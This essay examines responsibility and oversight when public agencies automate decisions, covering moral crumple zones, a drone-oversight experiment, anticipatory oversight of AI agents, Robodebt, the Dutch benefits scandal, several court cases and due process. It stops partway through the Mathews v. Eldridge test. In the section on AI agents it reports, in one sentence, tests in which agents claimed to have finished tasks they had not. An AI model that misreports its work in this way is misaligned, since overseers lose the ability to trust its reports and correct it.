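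Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission called the underlying problems systemic, but wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish points to people who were further away but had more control, such as the designers of the control room, the managers who had put up with clogged filters and hurried tests, and the regulators who had paid little attention to valve maintenance.

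Elish does not deny that the operators made matters worse. The evidence is largely press coverage, official statements and a later documentary, so it shows whom people blamed in public but not who was punished. It does support the narrower claim that the operators' share of the public blame was larger than their share of the control.

Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, put the aircraft into a stall. They could have corrected the mistake easily. Elish argues that the design of modern flight automation helps put pilots in this position, because it takes over most of the flying but leaves them to deal with its failures. The article also discusses the Uber test driver whose self-driving car killed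 a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the company and the state's authorities share the blame for that crash.

A moral crumple zone is the reverse of Nissenbaum's scapegoated computer. An official who says that "the system" made the decision is using the machine to avoid responsibility, while an agency that says "a trained caseworker reviewed this file" is using the caseworker in the same way. Both statements may be literally true of the same file. Judging them requires knowing what the caseworker could see, how long they had and what they could change. If the caseworker had the pay slips open on the screen and plenty of time to read them, calling them a moral crumple zone would also be an excuse.

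### An experiment on feeling responsible

People in such roles may also misjudge their own responsibility. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera. The screen then showed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group.

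A correct action was available in each of the first nine videos, but every action in the tenth led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had done less to cause it and had understood it less well. The effect on responsibility was large, with the number of available actions accounting for about 36 percent of the variation in the ranked ratings. But the groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly, so having any choice at all seems to have mattered more than the number of options.

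People in the one-action group felt less responsible, but they do not seem to have shifted that responsibility to the developer, since ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups. The result for the AI is less clear because the abstract reports no change in its ratings, while the results section reports a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

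Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making users feel less responsible, as long as some meaningful choice remains. They warn against pseudo-choices, which only look like choices, but their results for the final video suggest that the danger is greater than they allow. No action could have saved the drone in that video, yet participants with six options felt more responsible for the crash than those with one. They may have blamed themselves for not finding a way to prevent it.

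A welfare agency could produce the same feeling by giving caseworkers three buttons and no useful information. The caseworkers would then be more willing to accept blame but have no more control. Participants in the experiment could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, so people may not regard overriding as a real option just because they have an "override" button.

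Participants left with only one action made better decisions than those given a choice, as expected, because the AI always left the correct action available. That advantage would shrink or disappear with real software, which sometimes removes the right option. The participants were also not professional overseers and had nothing at stake, and the study measured how responsible they felt, not how responsible they were.

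### Setting the terms before the machine acts

Baum and colleagues discuss AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. There is little point in having an agent if a person must approve every step, but by the time someone reviews only the overall results, the harm may already have happened. Baum and colleagues propose supplementing the usual oversight with an "anticipatory" kind. Before the agent starts, the person in charge (the "principal") writes down its purposes, the limits of its authority, what it should weigh and when it must hand over to a human. Afterwards, the principal inspects what the agent did and revises the instructions.

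Their example is a research leader whose agent manages her email and declines meetings when her calendar is full. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most of them go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. She would not want this, yet she could not see it by checking refusals one at a time. Similarly, a welfare agency's agent might close incomplete claims strictly by the rules, and mostly close those of people who have no scanner. Looking for such patterns improves on reviewing single files, which is all most caseworkers can do.

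Baum and colleagues also have an answer to Matthias. They hold the principal "strictly answerable" for the kinds of harm that the principal's role requires them to guard against. Even a principal who is not at fault owes the people affected an explanation. The principal can justify what they did, excuse it or apologise, and is open to blame only if they can neither justify nor excuse it. If the software did not follow sound instructions, its provider must answer too. Neither party's duty reduces the other's, so Baum and colleagues expect an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap.

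The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to this kind of view on the grounds that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to avoid. Baum and colleagues reply that the principal had that opportunity earlier, when choosing precautions. Their reply works for a false match, since anyone who links two databases can foresee that some matches will be wrong, but it works less well for a kind of harm that nobody had imagined.

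Even where the reply succeeds, it does not show that anyone is to blame for an unforeseeable error, so Matthias's original gap remains. The woman gains an explanation, which is worth having, but Baum and colleagues leave open who should compensate her.

The bigger limitation is that the account covers only a single human principal, so it excludes cases in which several people share oversight or the principal is an institution. Both are true of a welfare agency. It therefore leaves the problem of many hands unsolved where it is most serious. An agency could appoint one official as principal, but if the ministry's savings target and the provider's default settings determine most of the instructions, that official would have to answer for terms that other people set. Baum and colleagues distinguish answering for a decision from being blamed for it, but a newspaper or an employer may not, and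 the official could then become another moral crumple zone.

Baum and colleagues also doubt that current agents meet the requirements they set out. In one set of tests they cite, agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, which would mislead any principal who relied on those reports. They conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and cannot yet have it, organisations should wait before deploying them. If an agency knows this and goes ahead anyway, its leaders can deserve blame for that choice, even if nobody could have predicted the particular error.

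## How did Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal happen, and who answered for them?

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a Federal Court judgment of June 2026, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly reclaimed childcare benefit from tens of thousands of parents and treated many of them as fraudsters. Both governments have since had to explain these harms in public, and inquiries in both countries have published much of what officials knew and when.

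### How averaging invents a debt

Australian working-age benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Robodebt started from tax office records of people's annual income. The software divided that income evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she claims benefit and correctly reports no earnings. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight.

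| Per fortnight | In work (13 fortnights) | On benefit (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$50 |
| Alleged overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

She owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850. Averaging also understates her earnings while she was working, but that doesn't reduce the debt, because she claimed no benefit then.

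Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Carney (2026) reports in *Australian Social Services Scandals* that, according to the department's own data, fewer than one in ten of its clients did. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, points out that students were especially exposed to errors because the Australian tax year starts in July and the academic year does not.

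### Who had to prove what

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, wrote to people whose reported earnings differed from their averaged earnings and asked them to explain the difference. If they did not, it treated the average as proof of a debt. It then took the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

Normally the government has to prove that someone owes it money, but Robodebt made people prove that they didn't. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, identifies this reversal of the burden of proof as one of the scheme's legal faults, alongside the averaging. The scheme also reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, so someone could fail to disprove a debt because a former employer had closed or they had thrown away an old payslip, even though a missing payslip is not evidence that a person worked.

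Some people had the documents but could not easily reach anyone to discuss them. According to Carney, the department designed the scheme to push people to a website instead of its staff, and for a time it deliberately left phone numbers off the notices.

Before Robodebt, staff averaged income only as a last resort, in cases they reviewed by hand. They reviewed about 20,000 files with discrepancies for each year, and those reviews had probably already uncovered most of the overpayments, according to a passage of the official inquiry's findings reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. The new plan projected 866,857 interventions and savings of about A$1 billion. The department therefore planned to extend its searches to people who were less likely to owe anything, and to remove the staff who might have noticed when they didn't.

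The department over-relied on the software as an institution. It acted on the software's output while holding data that contradicted the assumption behind it, and in most cases no individual caseworker had deferred to the software.

### The warnings

Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, ministers were briefed that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, agreed that officials should develop the plan along with the necessary changes.

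By 3 March, the draft proposal for cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and said that no legislation was needed. It also said, falsely, that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

After heavy public criticism, the department paused the scheme in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined it. In April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme complied with the law, and the department resumed it. Beach recounts that the official inquiry later found the report had been obtained through deception involving the Department of Social Services. An outside check like this offers little protection if the body under investigation can withhold the relevant legal advice.

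People who challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace a department's decision with its own, often won. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister says the tribunal ruled against averaging at least 424 times. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member whose articles this section draws on, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful.

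The government neither appealed its losses at the tribunal nor changed its policy. An appeal to a court might have produced a ruling against the whole scheme, whereas accepting a loss at the tribunal meant giving up only one debt. The right to contest decisions protected the people who won their cases, but protecting everyone else depended on officials applying the tribunal's decisions more widely, and the department kept making the same mistake.

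In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was impermissible. Nobody finalised or acted on the advice, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* says the department also failed to pass it on promptly to Human Services, which was collecting the money. Human Services did not brief the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, until August 2019. The next month the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful, and in November the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone.

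The delay mattered because the scheme grew. The Australian Government's *Government response Royal Commission Robodebt Scheme* counts 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 under the versions that followed. About 81 percent of the reviews came after the problems had become public. An early stop would probably have prevented a large share of the harm, but the exact share is uncertain because not every review produced a debt.

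### The money and the misfeasance claim

Robodebt victims began a class action in November 2019, arguing that the government had unjustly enriched itself and had been negligent. They settled for about A$112 million, and Justice Murphy of the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021. He called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful.

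That evidence came from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel testimony and documents. It found that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal" and made public thousands of documents that the victims' lawyers did not have in 2021. Two members of the class action then sought to appeal against the settlement so that they could claim misfeasance in public office.

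Misfeasance in public office is a civil wrong for which a court can award compensation. As Beach sets out the test, claimants must show that:

- a public officer did something beyond their legal powers;
- the officer did it while claiming to perform public duties;
- the officer knew the act was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and intended, foresaw or was recklessly indifferent to the harm; and
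- the act caused the claimants damage.

Carelessness alone does not make an official liable. An official who honestly believed that averaging was lawful because staff had done it for years would not be liable, however unreasonable the belief, but one who had read advice that it was unlawful and carried on without caring whether the advice was right might be.

The claim concerned the conduct of five senior officials, and the victims argued that the government, as the officials' employer, was liable for it. The parties reached a new settlement after mediation in July 2025, and Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The claim therefore never went to trial, and no court has found that anyone committed misfeasance over Robodebt. Beach said that the officials' states of mind would have been the main dispute at a trial, that the case was stronger for the period after 2017, and that holding the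 government liable for its officials would have been "smooth sailing".

The settlement provides up to A$475 million in compensation, in addition to the A$112 million from 2021. It also provides up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. A$35 million of the compensation goes to the company that funded the litigation, though the court left time for an appeal over that sum. People who repaid unlawful debts can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. Others who had such debts raised against them can take A$1,000 if they show some loss. Either group can instead ask for an individual assessment and may receive up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness, among other losses. A new category covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death.

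About 116,000 people had registered, far fewer than the 433,000 the government had pursued. One objector argued that many victims were unlikely to realise they had to register, since they had not needed to in 2021. The government expected the administrator to start paying before the end of 2026 and promised to exempt the payments from tax and benefit deductions, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. The court estimates that individual assessments will take until July 2028.

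### Findings against individuals

In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. After complaints, the inspector of the anti-corruption commission found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and the commission reconsidered.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had told Social Services officials in 2015 that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew that averaging was central to it. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled, or tried to mislead, the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services. It did not refer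 Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions they had made to investigators were not admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

The two inquiries disagreed about Morrison. He had been told in February that the law must change, and a few weeks later his department said it need not. The Royal Commission thought he should have asked why. The National Anti-Corruption Commission saw no reason to fault him for missing the discrepancy. It said the scheme was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission, the cabinet committee worked mainly from summaries, and ministers had to trust their departments' assurances to get through the work.

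This defence resembles the argument about overloaded caseworkers, whose mistakes Jovchevski and colleagues do not count as automation bias. It is a good defence against a charge of dishonesty but a weaker one against the charge that he failed in his duties, because a minister has more influence over how cabinet works than a caseworker has over the time allowed per file. Three months after the anti-corruption findings, Beach still described Robodebt as an abrogation of ministerial responsibility.

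A separate inquiry for the public service considered 16 people and found that 12 of them had broken its code of conduct a total of 97 times. According to ACOSS, a federation of welfare charities, Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon, accounted for 25 of those breaches. Both had left the public service, so the commissioner could not sanction them. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* explains that even the power to make findings about former department heads was unclear until parliament amended the law in August 2024.

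### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, based on parents' estimates, and settles the correct amount afterwards. After a much-publicised fraud by organised gangs in 2013, politicians pressed the authority to be stricter. Special teams investigated childcare agencies they suspected of helping parents to cheat, and stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used those agencies. In 2014, about 300 families who used an agency in Eindhoven lost their benefit.

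The authority also used a risk classification model, which learned from past cases and scored applications from 0 to 1. Officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about why a score was high. Without that information, an official can search the file for something suspicious but cannot judge whether there was good reason to flag it.

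One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that using this indicator was discriminatory and unnecessary. Lawful residence can affect a person's right to the benefit, but being a foreign national does not make a lawful resident more likely to cheat. The tax authority had also kept records of second nationalities that it should have deleted.

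A false suspicion was so damaging because the authority reclaimed benefits on an all-or-nothing basis. Suppose a mother has €12,000 in childcare costs, receives €10,000 in benefit and should pay the other €2,000 herself, but can prove only €1,500 of that payment. A proportionate approach would recognise €11,500 of her costs and reclaim about €417. The authority would reclaim the full €10,000. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which usually barred them from a payment plan.

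This rule came from the tax authority's interpretation of the legislation, not from software. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld that interpretation for years, until October 2019. Dutch parents therefore had less help from judges than Australians had from the tribunal, although neither group could stop the practice by winning a single case.

The Dutch tax authority also ignored a warning from one of its lawyers. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen advised that the authority had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. She later joined the government as the junior minister in charge of compensation.

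A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the tax authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also criticised ministers, parliament and the courts. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Rutte's party won the election two months later, and he formed another cabinet with the same coalition partners. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 over its use of nationality data, and €3.7 million in 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The tax authority is part of the state, so it paid both fines with public money.

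The Dutch government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, even if it had wrongly reclaimed less, and further compensation to those who had lost more. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied and the state had accepted roughly 40,000 as victims, but many were still waiting for a decision on their further losses. The basic payment is far larger than Australia's A$1,750, although the Australian government had separately repaid the money it took. Assessing each family's full losses has been very slow, and the individual assessments under the Australian settlement could be slow too.

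### How much was the software's fault?

Averaging would have been unlawful even if a clerk had done it by hand. The Australian scheme used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, and Carney cites an article by the social policy scholar Paul Henman, who denies in its title that the scheme was a "techno-failure". The Royal Commission nevertheless called "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm, in a passage that IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes.

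These views are compatible if one asks what would have happened without each cause. Automation explains the scale of the harm better than its origin or duration. Without it, staff would probably still have averaged incomes in some of the cases they reviewed by hand and raised some unlawful debts, but they could not have reviewed hundreds of thousands of people. Without averaging, the software would still have sent worrying letters, but people who did not reply would not have been given debts as a result. Some people supplied their real income after receiving a letter, and the debts the department calculated from it were lawful. They receive nothing from the 2026 settlement. If officials had heeded the 2014 advice, the scheme would have needed new legislation or a different method. If they had stopped in early 2017, most of the reviews would never have happened.

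Software mattered less in the Dutch scandal than in Robodebt. The families in Eindhoven lost their benefit because investigators suspected their childcare agency, so removing the risk model would not have helped them. For parents the model selected, it added a discriminatory reason for suspicion, and the all-or-nothing rule then turned small gaps in their paperwork into ruinous debts. A fair model would have spread those debts more evenly across nationalities, but they would have been just as harsh.

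Carney cites a wider list of causes from the legal researcher Maarten Bouwmeester, who has studied the Dutch scandal. It includes political pressure for stricter welfare rules, secrecy about how systems work, complicated appeals and a lack of legal aid, none of which better software would remove.

The legal responses addressed some of the earlier critiques more than others. To help people contest decisions, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a clear path to review, plain explanations of automated decisions and access to algorithms for independent experts. It also recommended a body to audit such systems for fairness and bias. The Dutch regulator acted on discrimination. Automation bias understandably hardly featured in the Australian litigation, since the department had removed from the process most of the people who could have exhibited it.

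Neither scandal fits Andreas Matthias's responsibility gap, in which a learning machine behaves in ways that nobody could have predicted. Anyone could have found Robodebt's error with the woman's 13 payslips, and several people did find it. Investigators could identify the people who might deserve blame, but they had difficulty proving what each had known, and some had left before anyone could discipline them. In the Netherlands, prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal case against the tax authority, partly because the state is largely immune from prosecution for its public tasks. The whole cabinet resigned without settling which minister had done what.

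## May a public official hand a decision over to a machine?

Robodebt's debts were unlawful because they were based on averaged income, but a court can also reject an accurate decision because the wrong person, or no person, made it.

In Australia, Britain and other common-law countries, when a statute gives a power to an official, nobody else may use it unless the statute allows this, expressly or by implication. Government could hardly work without such permission. Australia's tax commissioner, for example, may waive interest on late tax, but receives too many requests to read them all. The commissioner has therefore delegated the power to deputy commissioners, and junior officers may use it in a deputy's name. Everyone in this chain is a person with legal authority. An official can consult a program for information, but on the usual view cannot delegate a power to it without further legislation.

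A related rule forbids officials to "fetter" their discretion by binding themselves in advance to a policy that allows no exceptions. In a British case from 1970, British Oxygen challenged the government's refusal to subsidise any piece of equipment that cost less than £25. The company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, because a department may have such a policy as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say. A program that rejects every item under £25 applies the same policy without giving applicants a chance to argue for an exception.

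A caseworker who lets software stop payments without reviewing the cases may have broken the rule on delegation. One who opens every file but always follows the score may have broken the rule against fettering discretion. Neither rule depends on whether the software is accurate. The law here is closer to the philosophers' demand that a decision-maker be able to respond to reasons than to the psychologists' concern with error.

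### The tax office's letter

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Justices Kerr, Moshinsky and Derrington of Australia's Federal Court considered whether a computer-generated letter was a decision. Joseph Pintarich had filed his tax returns late and owed A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the tax office to waive all the interest. A tax officer discussed the request with both men, then entered some details into a template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter and sent it without the officer reading it first.

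The letter, which carried a deputy commissioner's name, said the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, including interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later said it had issued the letter in error, and in 2016 it waived only part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to waive interest in 2014 and could not use it again.

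All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would clear the whole debt, but Pintarich lost. The majority, Moshinsky and Derrington, held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had concluded only that Pintarich could have more time to pay. He had not decided anything about the interest, and wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much. The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair, but expected such mix-ups to be rare.

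Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation that a human mind lies behind each decision might soon be an "artefact of the past", because departments already relied on automated systems to decide cases in bulk. He would have asked whether the officer was doing his normal work and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. In his view, an officer who dictated a letter and signed a mistyped version without checking it would still have made a decision. Kerr also doubted that such cases would remain rare. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018).

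The dissent seems more convincing, at least for letters that people act on. Under the majority's test, the force of a letter depends on what an officer was thinking, and usually only the agency has evidence of that. The agency can stay silent if it likes the letter and call the officer as a witness if it regrets it. The tax office could also have argued that the officer had made a decision but a legally defective one, but it chose not to.

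The ruling is narrow. The majority called its test a general statement that might not suit every issue, and the case concerned an officer's slip, not a system that an agency had set up to decide alone. Its reasoning is still a problem for such systems, because if a program grants or refuses a benefit and no human has considered the claim, there may be no decision in law. When a person does take part, however, the test is easy to pass. An officer who glances at a score and agrees with it has reached a conclusion, so the test offers little protection against automation bias.

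### Treating the computer's answer as the official's

A parliament can remove the doubt by "deeming" a computer's output to be an official's decision, so that the law treats it as one even if no official made it. Kerr cites section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an example. Similarly, Australian social security law allows the head of the department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions under the head's control, and treats each decision as the head's own.

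Deeming a computer's decision to be an official's gives someone who is refused a benefit a decision to challenge and an official who must defend it. It does not make the decision lawful. The social security deeming provision was already in force during Robodebt, but it could not validate a debt based on income averaging, because the head of the department had no power to raise that debt either.

Deeming a program's answer to be an official's decision works best for fixed rules. A program can check whether an applicant is over 18 as well as any official can. But the tax statute in Pintarich's case lets the commissioner waive interest when "satisfied" that it would be fair and reasonable to do so. Under a deeming provision, the law would treat the commissioner as satisfied about a case that no one had considered. Parliament can enact that fiction, and the statute's wording then determines whether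 officials must still make exceptions.

### Aged care and disability support

Australian aged care shows what can happen when staff cannot make exceptions. Independent MP Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) states that for most of a year an algorithm made the final decision on older people's funding, and that nobody could override its mistakes. Complaints built up and the Ombudsman opened an investigation. The government relented only after what Chaney calls a Senate revolt, and the resulting change applies only when a result is "clearly incorrect".

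Suppose the tool gives a man a low level of funding because he can wash and dress himself, but the assessor learns that he has twice left the gas on. Without an override, the assessor can see the problem but cannot correct it. Training against automation bias would not help, because the assessor has not deferred to the tool. The new standard helps if the result is plainly wrong, but it may not help if the assessor merely thinks a higher level would suit the man better, as in many disagreements about care.

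A similar dispute arose over the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities. In 2026 the government proposed a bill to contain the scheme's costs. The Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre in Sydney, told a Senate inquiry that the bill would allow the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme to automate many types of decision. Writing for UTS (2026), the institute's Edward Santow and Sarah Sacher objected that the bill expressly included decisions involving discretion and evaluative judgment, such as how much support a person needs.

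Santow and Sacher would have worried less about a bill confined to simple decisions with clear criteria. This bill went further, and for automated decisions it also replaced the usual internal review by a more senior officer with a power for the chief executive to intervene at will. It required the government to issue guidance on automation but did not specify what the guidance should cover. They point out that where an override has replaced internal review elsewhere, as with visas, officials use it only in highly exceptional circumstances.

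Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026 and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the NDIS (2026). Santow and Sacher described the bill as introduced, and both houses later amended it, so their account does not establish what the Act permits. The Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), which summarises the Senate's amendments, lists no change to the automation provisions. The House of Representatives made its own amendments on 1 July, and those could have limited automation.

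The same summary describes a deemed decision that needs no computer. If the agency has not answered a request to reassess someone's support plan within 90 days, the law treats the request as refused, so the person can seek a review. The summary also notes that, from January 2028, entry to the scheme will depend on a standardised assessment of what a person can do. A legislature can make automation easier without mentioning software by limiting the circumstances an official may consider, which leaves less discretion to fetter.

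On 7 September 2026 Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, which would set one standard for the whole federal government. Agencies would have to be open about where they automate decisions, provide human oversight and an override for high-risk ones, and offer a fast review. The Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended a legislated framework in 2023. The bill is a private member's bill and cannot pass the House without support from the governing party, which holds a majority there.

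The bill responds to the demand that people be able to contest decisions, and it would cover aged care, disability support and other benefits together. But an override protects people only if staff use it, and participants in the drone experiment hardly ever rejected the options they were given.

### German and French limits

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated administrative decisions only if legislation permits them and the authority has neither discretion nor any margin of judgment. France also restricts the kind of software that may be used. In June 2018 its Constitutional Council upheld a law that lets public bodies base some individual decisions on an algorithm alone. The Council reasoned that officials do not abandon their powers if they have defined the algorithm's rules and criteria in advance.

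That reasoning does not apply to software that changes its own rules. The Council therefore held that such software cannot be the sole basis for an individual decision unless the body responsible controls and validates the changes. The body must also understand the software well enough to explain to people, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it handled their cases.

The French limit addresses Andreas Matthias's worry about machines that keep learning in use. It does not bar a fraud model that an agency trains once and then freezes, and it would not have stopped Robodebt, which used a fixed averaging method. The German rule would bar a fully automated judgment about someone's support needs, however simple the program. It therefore protects discretionary decisions better, but it is an ordinary statute, so the German parliament can make exceptions. The French limit is harder to remove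 because it rests on the constitution.

### The cancelled humanities grants

In April 2025 the United States government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, writers and institutions. On 7 May 2026 a federal trial judge in Manhattan ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the cancellations were unlawful (McMahon, 2026).

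President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated their grants for links to DEI and passed the list to two employees of DOGE, the president's cost-cutting team. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and a reason in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither employee read the grant applications.

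ChatGPT returned "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes and for a project to recover ancient Jewish writings attributed to Moses. Fox added the answers to the spreadsheets that DOGE used to choose which grants to cancel.

Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons for cancelling grants. He asked DOGE to spare grants if the reasons given showed no connection with DEI, but acknowledged in the same email that "it's your decision". The DOGE employees rejected his advice, wrote the cancellation notices and sent them with his name typed at the bottom.

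McMahon found that DOGE had no legal authority over the grants. Congress had given that authority to NEH's chair, and McDonald's name on the notices was only a "fig leaf". McDonald could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not, which McMahon took as a sign that he had not really decided. McMahon also found that the cancellations violated the First Amendment, because the government had penalised grant holders for the viewpoints it saw in their work, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) quotes the finding that DOGE "blatantly used protected characteristics", such as race and gender, to choose which grants to cancel.

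The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument", according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*. In Helen Nissenbaum's terms, the government was using the computer as a scapegoat. McMahon also suspected that ChatGPT had supplied reasons because it inferred that Fox wanted them. That is possible, but the judgment cites no test of it, and the words "at all" in the question may alone explain many of the answers.

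The ruling does not forbid officials from using a language model. DOGE would have lacked authority even if Fox had read every application. If McDonald had freely chosen the grants himself using the same question, the objection about DOGE's authority would have disappeared, but the two constitutional objections would have remained. The case is also not an obvious example of automation bias, since Fox was looking for more grants to cancel and had little reason to doubt a tool that kept finding them.

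Both this court and the majority in *Pintarich* looked beyond the name on a letter to determine who had actually made the decision. As a result, the Australian tax office was not bound by its own letter, while the government in the New York case could not rely on McDonald's name.

McMahon declared the cancellations without legal effect, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge ruled DOGE grant cuts violated First and Fifth Amendments*. PBS News' *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* reports that it was unclear on the day of the ruling whether the government would appeal. The government had 60 days to appeal, so anyone relying on the ruling would need to check whether it did. Even without an appeal, other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's decision.

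## What does due process require when a machine decides?

The judge in the humanities grants case asked who had really made the decision. American courts can also ask whether the government followed a fair procedure. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments bar the federal government and the states from taking a person's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". That protection covers welfare payments, and people who challenged benefit cuts made by an algorithm have won most often on due process grounds.

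### A hearing before the payments stop

In the late 1960s, New York City sent welfare recipients a letter explaining why it was stopping their payments at least seven days before it did so. They could object in writing to a more senior official, but could get a full hearing only after the payments had stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Supreme Court held that the hearing had to come first (Brennan, 1970). Someone who qualifies for welfare may have nothing to live on while waiting, and trying to find food and rent money leaves little energy for fighting an agency.

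The city therefore had to let recipients speak to the decision-maker and question witnesses against them. The decision-maker had to be impartial, could not have taken part in the original decision, and had to rely only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing. Brennan accepted that the city would probably never recover money it paid to ineligible people in the meantime.

Automated scores fit these rules badly. A recipient can question a caseworker about what the caseworker saw, but cannot cross-examine a program. An official who adopts a score without knowing how the program produced it is also relying on something that nobody presented at the hearing.

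### The test in Mathews v. Eldridge

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) reached the opposite result for disability benefits. It told courts to weigh:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and the probable value of more procedure;
- the government's interest, including the cost of more procedure.

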